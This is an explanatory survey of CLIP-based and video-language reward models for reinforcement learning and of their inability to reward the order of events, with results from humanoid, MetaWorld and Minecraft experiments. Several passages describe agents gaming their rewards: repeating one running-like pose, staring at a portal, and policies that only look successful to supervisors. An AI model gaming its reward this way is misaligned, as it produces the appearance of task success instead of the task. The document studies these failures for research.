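# Single-frame image rewards and video-language rewards for goals defined by the order of events

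## Rewards from image-text and video-text models, and goals defined by order

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Since the early 2020s, researchers have often taken the reward from a pretrained model that compares images or video of the agent with a written description of the task. These rewards work less well for goals that depend on the order of events. A single image can show that a simulated robot is kneeling, but not that a robot rinsed a cup before putting it on a shelf.

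### What a reward does and why it is hard to write

At each moment the environment is in some state, for instance the positions of a robot's joints and of the objects around it. The agent picks an action, the state changes, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. The record of one attempt is a trajectory, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of a trajectory in the usual way, as the discounted sum of its rewards:

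return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the designer's goal affects what the agent learns only through the rewards.

Most work uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what came before. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward that expresses it to the agent. They also note that a reward both defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that let the agent find a solution in reasonable time.

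Both jobs are hard to do by hand. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *RoboCLIP* that even for lifting an object, a useful reward would grow with the object's height, which a robot with only a camera can't measure directly. In practice, designers use trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers had designed rewards for self-driving cars and found that all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably.

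*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this tuning. A simple success signal matches the designer's intent but may come so rarely that the agent learns nothing from it, while extra terms that guide the agent may reward the wrong behavior. The paper reports that in a standard set of tasks for simulated humanoids, two scripted policies, one hopping while facing backwards and the other rocking in place, earned about as much reward as trained policies that scored highly on walking and crawling.

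Reinforcement learning needs a great many judgments of the agent's behavior. People could watch the agent and score it, but a pretrained model used for this purpose, called a reward model, costs much less per judgment and can score every step. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, add that human supervisors who cannot check every frame may be fooled by a policy that only looks successful. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, likewise attribute the continuing interest in these models to their ability to supply frequent rewards, in many settings, without human supervision.

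A video-based reward can only reflect what the camera shows. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people rated videos for task completion. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's own scores on simple table-top manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on robots that assist patients (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force. The paper predicts that models that judge from video will have the same problem.

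### How CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into a reward

Much of this work builds on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Both lists have the same length, so an image and a sentence become vectors in the same space.

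Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows, u and v, point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

These similarities mean nothing until contrastive training raises them for matching pairs and lowers them for mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch allows more than a billion pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. For each image, training converts the similarities to all the texts in the batch into probabilities and penalises the model when the true text gets a low probability. It then does the same for each text over all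 the images. The researchers had first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but found that a model learned much more efficiently by choosing the right caption as a whole.

CLIP is trained to tell an image's caption from the others in the batch, which puts little pressure on it to learn more than that task requires. If the objects in a picture are enough to identify the right caption, CLIP may not learn finer distinctions, and that gap would affect everything built on it.

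Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP to compute a reward without training it further. They embed a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" once, then render and embed an image of each state the agent visits. The reward for a state is the cosine similarity between its image embedding and the sentence embedding, which makes this a single-frame image reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm runs as it would with any other reward. The method worked for kneeling and several other poses, but Rocamonde and colleagues limited it to goals of reaching a certain state and suggested that going further would take models that encode video. A score computed from one image cannot depend on the order of earlier images because it has no access to them.

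### What a video-text model adds

A video-text model compares a description with several frames at once. *CLIP4Clip* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2021) built one on CLIP to find videos from written queries. The model samples one frame per second, runs each through CLIP's image encoder, combines the embeddings into a single video embedding, and takes its cosine similarity with the text embedding. The component that combines the frame embeddings is called the temporal aggregator, a term *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses for the same component in MineCLIP, its reward model for the game Minecraft.

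The simplest aggregator averages the frame embeddings. An average doesn't depend on the order of the items, so a model with this aggregator is order-blind, meaning it gives the same frames the same score in any order. Luo and colleagues also tried two aggregators that can represent order. One was an LSTM, a network that processes the frames one after another and keeps a running memory. The other was a transformer, which compares all the frames with one another and receives a code for each frame's position in the sequence.

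On a standard collection of 10,000 web videos, the three methods performed almost equally: averaging ranked the right video first for 42.1% of queries, the transformer for 42.0% and the LSTM for 41.7%. Luo and colleagues recommended averaging for small datasets and learned aggregators for large ones, but averaging is still used at large scale. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's encoder on 22 million captioned videos, represented each video by the average of eight frame embeddings, and beat models that process frames jointly on common video classification tests. Tests like these mostly measure whether a model can recognize what a video contains. A clip of someone baking a chocolate cake is easy to tell from a football match with the frames in any order, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can judge a procedure.

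A video-language reward scores a clip of the agent's behaviour instead of a single image. MineCLIP scores a moving window of the latest 16 frames, while RoboCLIP scores the whole episode and gives a single reward at the end. Some newer systems use a model that generates text instead of comparing embeddings. At each step, *SOLE-R1* (2026) gives such a model the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and the model's previous estimate of progress. The model writes out what has changed and what remains to be done, and its new estimate becomes the reward.

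### Goals that depend on order

A robot meets a temporally ordered goal only if certain events, called subgoals, happen in a certain order, whatever the final scene looks like. For example, the instruction "rinse the cup, then put it on the shelf" has two subgoals, rinsing the cup and putting it on the shelf, and a household robot must complete them in that order.

The last frame is enough to judge an end-state goal such as "the cup is on the shelf". It is not enough for an ordered goal such as "rinse the cup, then put it on the shelf", because a robot that skips the rinse may leave exactly the same scene. Pooling all the frames of the attempt reveals the missing rinse, but a robot that shelves the cup, takes it down again and then rinses it can produce much the same collection of frames as one that did the task in the right order. Checking for a rinse at any point in the attempt and a cup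 on the shelf at the end would catch both mistakes, but this requires a record of the earlier rinse, which a score for the current frame does not keep.

Judging "the cup is being lifted" also depends on the order of frames, because a still of a cup in mid-air fits both lifting and lowering. But the order matters only over a second or so, which a short clip can cover. Rinsing and shelving may be minutes apart, so a 16-frame window taken at the shelf will not normally include the sink. A model that tells lifting from lowering perfectly could still be useless for judging whether the cup was rinsed before it was shelved.

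Theorists studied rewards of this kind long before anyone took rewards from pretrained models. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed decision processes whose reward may depend on the entire history, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) recounts. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that such tasks are more the norm than the exception, since people naturally describe many tasks as a series of steps. Whether a task needs the history depends on what the state contains. If a simulator keeps a variable that records whether the cup has been rinsed, a Markov reward can use it. A camera image usually contains no such record, and one remedy, which Parac and Ardon (2026) adopt in *RM-VLM*, is to add the missing memory as a separate component called a reward machine.

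### Three questions about order

Training can teach an agent to favour one behaviour over another only if the two earn different rewards. If the agent earns the same reward whether it rinses the cup before or after shelving it, more training will not teach it the right order.

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether a reward "handles" order: whether the form of the reward can express the order, whether the trained model's output actually depends on it, and whether an agent trained on the reward learns it.

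One can work out without experiments whether the form of a reward lets it depend on order. Wybitul and colleagues tested models on videos of household tasks, including a version of CLIP that averages 32 frame embeddings. They describe this version as insensitive to order "by construction", so a bigger model or more data would not help. Abel and colleagues prove that the form of Markov rewards also limits which tasks they can express, even when the agent observes the full state. In one example with two states and two actions, the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Either assignment is acceptable, but any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states. Markov rewards have a similar problem with the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

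A model whose architecture allows it to use frame order may not do so. The usual way to check is a shuffle test, which reorders or reverses the frames and leaves the descriptions unchanged. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) explains that reversing the frames should lower the score of a model that uses their order and have no effect on the score of one that ignores it. By this standard, some models do use order. *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* (2026) tested the transformer version of CLIP4Clip on clips where order matters. The model ranked the right clip first for 78.7% of queries with the frames in their original order, 59.3% with them shuffled and 36.0% with them reversed.

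Other video models show little or no sensitivity to the order of events. When Wybitul and colleagues tested ViCLIP, which takes video as its native input, on matching videos to descriptions that differed only in the order of the steps, it did barely better than a trivial baseline. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for AI-generated video, seven of eleven models did no better than chance on at least one of two tests, one using a clip's frames shuffled and the other using them frozen, regardless of how many frames the models received.

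Finding out what an agent learns requires training it, because a reward can rank every trajectory correctly and the agent can still learn nothing from it. If the reward comes only after both the rinse and the shelving, an agent that never happens to complete the full sequence never receives it. In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) argue that existing CLIP-based rewards often ignore the temporal structure of tasks. They split long grid-world tasks into ordered subgoals and used CLIP to estimate which stage the agent had reached. Their agents learned better than agents trained on earlier forms of reward.

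An agent can also get the order right under a reward that doesn't depend on order, if the environment allows no other order. A robot cannot take a banana out of a closed drawer, so it will open the drawer first regardless of the reward. Success on a task like that is poor evidence that the reward captures order. The cup is a better test, because the robot can put it on the shelf while it is still dirty.

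## CLIP scores for single frames: humanoid poses and the limit on order

The most direct test of a single-frame image reward is to give the agent no other reward. Rocamonde and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid robot, which learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, each from a one-sentence description.

### Training a humanoid from one sentence

The humanoid is a jointed figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its reward in a state s is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a sentence l and of the rendered image:

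R(s) = cos(CLIP_text(l), CLIP_image(image of s))

Rocamonde and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. For each pose, they used the first sentence they tried.

| Pose | Sentence given to CLIP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
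| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

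For each pose, the researchers picked the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One researcher then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the steps. This is a weak check because the only rater had a stake in the result, and the researchers acknowledge that the protocol might be biased. However, the gap between success rates of 100% and 0% is too wide to be explained by a lenient rater.

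The three weaker results probably do not all have the same cause. The humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator. Hands on hips and crossed arms both look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish such similar poses.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the simulation looked. With the default colours and camera, the agent knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, in which a car has to climb a hill, the agent also failed until the researchers made the scene look like a mountain. The researchers conjecture that realistic scenes work better because they resemble CLIP's training images.

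Balancing a pole on a cart, another simple task, can be a misleading test of a reward. The standard version ends the episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches balancing, because a longer episode collects more of it. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule so that success would depend on CLIP's scores.

They also tried to filter out the parts of the image embedding that have nothing to do with the task. For this they added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line L through the embeddings of the baseline sentence and the goal sentence. With g for the goal embedding and x for the image embedding, both scaled to length 1, the filtered reward is:

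R_reg(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(x) + (1 − α) · x − g‖²

Here proj_L(x) is the point on the line closest to x. Setting α to 0 gives the plain cosine similarity, and setting it to 1 keeps only the position along the line. The filter brought the kneeling reward closer to human judgments, especially for smaller CLIP models, but it did not enable the agent to master the three poses it had failed to learn. The success rates in the table are from training without the filter.

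### Larger models and the tasks the method leaves out

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models. The largest, ViT-bigG-14, produced an agent that knelt in every episode. The other three, including the second-largest, ViT-H-14, produced agents that never succeeded.

The rewards themselves improved much more gradually. The researchers had a person label images as kneeling or not kneeling and computed the correlation ρ between those labels and each model's scores. From this they derived the EPIC distance, a standard measure of how far apart two rewards are:

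D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 when the two rewards agree perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. It fell steadily as the CLIP models grew, but the agent's success jumped from 0% to 100% between the last two sizes. The experiment covered only one pose, with two training runs per model, so the exact threshold means little. Still, the result suggests that a modest improvement in a reward can determine whether an agent learns anything. A better image model may well fix the failure on crossed arms.

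The paper excludes tasks that depend on the order of events. It covers only "goal-based" tasks, where the ideal reward is 1 in every goal state and 0 everywhere else, because these are the easiest to specify with an image-text model. It measures success by how many steps the humanoid spends in the pose, regardless of when they occur. A humanoid that kneels for 50 steps and then stands for 50 therefore passes the kneeling test, as does one that stands for the first 50 and kneels for the last 50.

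### Why scores for single frames cannot state an order

Suppose an attempt has frames x₁ to x_T and the reward model gives each frame a score f(x). The sum of the scores is

f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_T)

and addition gives the same result in any order. The mean, the maximum and the minimum don't depend on order either. Using only the last score, f(x_T), does make the position of one frame matter, but it throws away everything that happened earlier.

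Suppose the sentence is "rinse the cup, then put it on the shelf", a frame of the robot rinsing the cup scores 0.3, and a frame of the cup on the shelf scores 0.4. These scores are invented, and each attempt has only two frames. The last column uses a discount of 0.9, so the second frame counts for nine tenths of its score.

| Attempt | Sum | Maximum | Last frame | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
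| Rinse, then shelve | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Shelve, then rinse | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Shelve and leave it there | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Rinse and keep rinsing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The plain sum does not distinguish the right order from the wrong one. The last-frame score does, but a robot that never rinses the cup also gets the maximum score. In every column, the robot that shelves the dirty cup and leaves it there scores at least as high as the one that follows the instruction.

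The discounted sum does depend on order, but in a way that has nothing to do with the instruction. The right order earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66 and the wrong order earns 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.67. For any scores and any discount γ, the difference between the right order and the wrong one is

(f(rinse) − f(shelf)) × (1 − γ)

so the discount always favours showing the higher-scoring frame first. The gap grows when the events are further apart. With the discount of 0.95 from the humanoid experiments and 20 steps between the two frames, those frames contribute 0.51 in the wrong order and 0.44 in the right one.

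Choosing other scores does not help. The right order beats endless rinsing only if the shelf frame scores higher than the rinse frame, because the two attempts differ only in their second frame. It beats shelving the dirty cup and leaving it only if the rinse frame scores higher than the shelf frame, because those attempts differ only in their first frame. These two conditions contradict each other. In a longer attempt, a robot that is free to stay in any scene does best by finding the highest-scoring one and remaining there. The method suits poses because this is what a designer wants for a goal such as kneeling.

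The same applies to rewards from other image models. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, take their reward from an image generator. They add noise to a frame and have the model predict the noise twice, once with the task description and once without. The reward is larger when the two predictions differ more, which tends to happen when the frame matches the description. A second term favours natural-looking frames. They note that a model that scores each image separately cannot be expected to teach speed, or in some cases direction. For such tasks they use a video generator to score short windows of consecutive frames.

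Rewards that don't use images can also lose information about order. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) discusses LEARN, an earlier method that scored play in the video game Montezuma's Revenge against written instructions. LEARN reduced the player's past actions to a count of each type. For "jump over the skull while going to the left", it gave higher scores to stretches of play with many jumps and many moves to the left, whatever their order. Cao and colleagues instead gave their model 15 frames from each stretch, and their agents averaged about 1,760 successful episodes, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. They also changed other things, including the language model, so the gain may not come from order.

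### What Abel and colleagues proved about Markov rewards

A CLIP reward is a Markov reward, since it depends only on the current state. Abel and colleagues studied what Markov rewards can express, using three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture.

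The task of using each of two actions in exactly one of two states shows why, and it is small enough to check by hand. Call the actions a and b. Then a-then-b and b-then-a are good trajectories, while a-then-a and b-then-b are bad. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the first and second state, the returns are:

- good: r₁(a) + γr₂(b) and r₁(b) + γr₂(a)
- bad: r₁(a) + γr₂(a) and r₁(b) + γr₂(b)

For any discount, the two good returns add up to the same total as the two bad ones, so the good returns cannot both be higher than both bad ones. This happens because a Markov reward for the second step cannot depend on the first action, even though the value of the second action does.

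Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew random sets of acceptable policies for each. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or shows that none exists.

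A Markov reward can get a robot to rinse a cup before shelving it if the state records whether the cup has been rinsed. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. With that record in the state, "shelve the cup if it has been rinsed, otherwise rinse it" is such a policy. If the state is only a camera image, and a rinsed cup looks just like an unrinsed one, the policy requires different actions for the same image, so the result does not apply.

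Skalse and Abate also think a reward should do more than make the right policy optimal. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should rank imperfect policies correctly too. A robot that shelves the cup unrinsed one time in ten should get a higher reward than one that does so half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that for several broad classes of tasks, Markov rewards can almost never produce the intended ranking.

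A larger image model would not give a CLIP reward memory or access to the part of the state missing from the image. A reward machine supplies the memory and can express tasks that Markov rewards cannot, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) shows in a comparison of 17 ways to specify an objective.

### When the order comes out right anyway

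A single-frame reward can still be enough if the earlier event leaves a visible trace. If rinsing turns a stained cup into a clean one, the designer can ask for "a clean cup on the shelf", which is an end-state goal. The reward model must be able to detect the trace. CLIP apparently had trouble telling crossed arms from arms at the sides, and a coffee stain on a distant cup is a smaller difference. The trace must also have only one likely cause, because a cup that was clean from the start would meet this goal without any rinsing.

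A reward for the final scene is also enough in principle when physics allows only one order of events, as with the banana in the closed drawer, where the drawer must open first. The agent may still struggle to learn the task, because the score for "a banana on the table" may not rise when the drawer opens, leaving the agent to find that first step by chance.

A designer can also switch the sentence partway through. The robot starts with "a robot rinsing a cup", and once a frame matches this well enough, the sentence changes to "a cup on a shelf". Suppose the rinse frame scores 0.3 on the first sentence, the shelf frame scores 0.4 on the second, and a frame that doesn't match the current sentence scores 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, the four attempts now earn:

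| Attempt | First frame | Second frame | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse, then shelve | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Shelve, then rinse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Shelve and leave it there | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Rinse and keep rinsing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.39 |

The right order now gets clearly more reward, even though every score still comes from a single image, because the switch records that the rinse has happened. This makes the switch a point of failure. If a frame of the robot merely standing at the sink scores high enough to trigger it, the robot can skip the rinse. And if the first sentence gives more reward than the second, the robot may gain by stopping just short of the threshold and staying there.

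### Comparing image and video rewards on the same tasks

Rocamonde and colleagues had hoped that video models would extend their approach. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what video adds by training agents on 19 simulated tasks with the same learning algorithm, TQC, and four different rewards. One group received only the reward that comes with each task, such as a reward for running at a set speed. The other three also received a visual reward, which came from single images in the style of Rocamonde and colleagues, from one score for a whole video as in RoboCLIP, or from the paper's own method, Multi-View Video Reward Shaping (MVR).

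MVR renders one in every nine episodes as a video from one of four camera angles. The video-text model ViCLIP then scores 64-frame segments against a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running". Doing this at every step would be too slow, so MVR trains a small network f to estimate how relevant a single state is to the task. The network takes the simulator's record of the state, such as the joint angles, as input, not an image.

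The network learns from pairs of segments. For state sequences s and s′, MVR computes the probability that s fits the task better:

P(s beats s′) = σ(mean of f over s − mean of f over s′)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. Training moves this probability towards the one implied by ViCLIP's scores for the two videos. A second training term gives similar representations to state sequences with similar video embeddings, which reduces the influence of the camera angle.

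The agent's reward then compares its current state with states from the ten sequences that ViCLIP has scored highest so far:

r(s) = r_task(s) + w × average of log σ(f(s) − f(s′)) over reference states s′

The second term is a penalty, weighted by w, that shrinks as the agent's states become as relevant as the reference states. Luo, Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as vanishing once the agent behaves like the reference examples. Under the formula, it instead settles near log ½, about −0.69, but a roughly constant penalty has little effect on the agent's behavior. On one sitting task, the penalty's average size late in successful episodes fell to about 23% of its value early in training.

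MVR learns from video, but its reward does not depend on the order of states. The comparison uses only the average of the network f over the states in a segment, so f could not represent the difference even if ViCLIP scored one order much higher than another. ViCLIP scores whether a stretch of movement in the video looks like running, and f assigns the credit to the states in that stretch. That can work well for a gait, which repeats the same states.

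### Poses and motions in the humanoid results

Nine of the tasks come from HumanoidBench, a set of tests for a simulated humanoid. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the return over three training runs, measured by the benchmark's own reward. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Task reward only | With single images | With whole video | With MVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Motions* | | | | |
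| Walk | 511 ± 299 | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 927 ± 2 |
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 749 ± 57 |
| Climb and descend stairs | 283 ± 121 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | 209 ± 166 |
| Walk over slopes | 515 ± 106 | 163 ± 41 | 494 ± 22 | 735 ± 143 |
| *Poses* | | | | |
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 729 ± 102 | 850 ± 109 | 919 ± 29 |
| Sit on a fixed chair | 822 ± 101 | 294 ± 65 | 554 ± 245 | 861 ± 19 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 512 ± 155 | 323 ± 46 | 559 ± 192 | 757 ± 109 |
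| Balance on a board | 257 ± 54 | 654 ± 335 | 216 ± 18 | 300 ± 58 |
| Balance, moving pivot | 92 ± 11 | 107 ± 25 | 97 ± 18 | 96 ± 11 |

Image scores did the most harm on motions. Adding them cut the return for running from 648 to 15 and made the agent worse on stairs and slopes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent can raise its image score by repeating the one pose that looks most like running, whereas real running alternates between poses. On pose tasks, image scores helped with standing and perhaps with balancing on the board, but hurt on both sitting tasks.

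On average, MVR beat the image reward by about 465 points on the four motions and about 165 on the five poses. Its gains over the task reward alone were similar for both, at about 166 points on motions and 134 on poses. So video's advantage over images is mainly in motion, but much of what MVR adds to an ordinary reward concerns how a pose looks. On the movable chair, for instance, the task reward is high whenever the humanoid is close to the chair, even if it is sitting on the edge or on a chair leg. MVR gives those positions a lower reward, but a single well-chosen image could in principle reveal the same mistakes.

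Using video does not guarantee improvement. The reward based on one score per episode performed about as well on average as the task reward alone on both groups of tasks. MVR did better with the same ViCLIP model by scoring individual states, which gives the agent more information about which parts of an episode were good.

The size of these gaps should be treated with caution. The image reward used CLIP ViT-H-14, the same size of model that failed completely at kneeling in the experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, and a larger model might have done better on the poses. To save computing time, the agents also learned from a network that imitated CLIP's scores rather than from CLIP itself. A closer comparison kept the rest of MVR but replaced ViCLIP's video scores with CLIP's image scores. This also lowered performance, which supports the case for video.

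The learning algorithm also matters. With SAC, the algorithm that Rocamonde and colleagues used, MVR improved standing and walking over slopes but scored lower than the task reward alone on running and on the movable chair. Agents could not learn these tasks from MVR's visual reward alone, scoring below 10 out of 1,000 on all four tasks that Luo, Zhang and colleagues tried, including standing.

### Manipulation tasks, and whether any of them tests order

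The other ten tasks come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects on a table. Every reward led to perfect success on closing a tap, closing a window and pressing a handle. On the remaining seven, the average success rates over five training runs were:

| Task | Task reward only | With single images | With whole video | With MVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Push an object past a wall | 10% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
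| Push a block backward | 60% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Pull a stick | 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Push an object | 10% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Place a cube on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Unplug a peg | 30% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| *Average of all ten tasks* | 44% | 47% | 51% | 54% |

The differences are much smaller here than on the humanoid tasks. Results varied so much between runs that the three-point difference between MVR and the whole-video reward could easily be due to chance. Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller differences partly to the short episodes, in which even one score at the end gives the agent a useful signal.

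None of the 19 tasks tests the order of separate events. Each humanoid task asks for one continuous activity, and the walking, stairs and slopes tasks share the same sentence, "a humanoid robot walking". Some manipulation tasks have stages, such as picking up the cube before placing it on the shelf, or grasping the hammer before striking with it. But these stages are physically impossible to reverse, so a reward that ignores order is at no disadvantage. A test of order would need two events that the robot could carry out in either order, with only one order rewarded. One change that Luo, Zhang and colleagues list, giving the agent a different sentence for each stage, would help with such a task.

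## Minecraft: MineCLIP with and without a sense of order

Fan and colleagues built two versions of MineCLIP, their reward model for Minecraft. One averages the embeddings of 16 video frames, which discards their order, and the other combines them with a transformer, which can use it. Both versions learned from the same videos and rewarded agents on the same twelve tasks, so comparing the agents might show how much using frame order helps. Agents trained with the transformer version did far better on some tasks, but order is only one of several possible reasons.

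In Minecraft, players explore a world of blocks, gather materials, make tools, build things and fight monsters. MineDojo, the benchmark released with MineCLIP, has about 3,100 tasks described in English. For the 1,581 programmatic tasks, such as milking a cow, a program checks the game's internal state to determine success. The 1,560 creative tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", have no such check.

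The check for a programmatic task uses only the current state of the world. It can show that the agent is carrying a bucket of milk and some wool, but not which it got first, unless the game records the order.

### From YouTube clips to a score

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items and kept 640,000 matching passages. For each passage, they cut out a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around a random moment and used the passage as the clip's description.

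MineCLIP scores a clip using 16 evenly spaced frames. CLIP's image encoder turns each frame into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the temporal aggregator combines the 16 embeddings into one. The aggregator is a mean with no learned parameters in the averaging version and a two-layer transformer in the attention version. Two more small layers adjust the combined embedding, and the model compares it with a sentence embedding from CLIP's text encoder.

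Contrastive training then matches the clips with their narration. It updates only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder. Clips of different activities are usually easy to tell apart with the frames in any order, so this training does little to make the transformer use order.

MineCLIP computes an agent's reward at every step by scoring the latest 16 frames of the agent's view. The image encoder processes each frame separately, so the program can reuse the embeddings of the 15 older frames and encode only the new one.

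### The Direct and Delta rewards

Fan and colleagues tried two ways of turning MineCLIP's output into a reward. Both compare the latest frames with the goal sentence and with several other sentences. For the goal "shear a sheep", the others might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". MineCLIP converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and P is the probability of the goal sentence.

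The first formula, Direct, pays the amount by which P exceeds blind guessing among N sentences:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four sentences, the probability of guessing correctly is 0.25, so a probability of 0.85 gives a reward of 0.60 and a probability of 0.20 gives a reward of zero. The cut-off at zero removes estimates below chance, which Fan and colleagues considered too uncertain to use.

Direct worked well for animals and monsters, which move around constantly. It worked less well for static targets such as a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game world. Agents could learn to stare at the portal without walking up to it, since every step spent staring earned a reward. The second formula, Delta, pays only for a change in the probability:

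r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

Under Delta, an agent that stands still and stares earns almost no reward, while one that moves to a better view earns a reward immediately. Fan and colleagues used Direct for the animal and monster tasks and Delta for the creative tasks.

Delta may look like a record of progress, but it keeps no memory of earlier events. Without a discount, the rewards of an episode with T steps add up to

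(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_{T−1}) = P_T − P₀

Without discounting, all the scores between the first and last cancel out. With the discount of 0.99 used in these experiments, a hundredth of each intermediate probability remains, with more weight on earlier ones. Neither formula can make a reward at the sheep depend on whether the agent has already visited the cow.

### Success rates with the two versions

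Fan and colleagues trained one agent for each group of four tasks. The table gives the average success rate and spread over three training runs, each tested on 200 episodes.

| Task | Attention | Averaging | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Animals* | | | | |
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
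| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| *Monsters* | | | | |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
| Combat Pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
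| *Creative* | | | | |
| Find Nether Portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | – |
| Find Ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | – |
| Dig Hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | – |
| Lay Carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | – |

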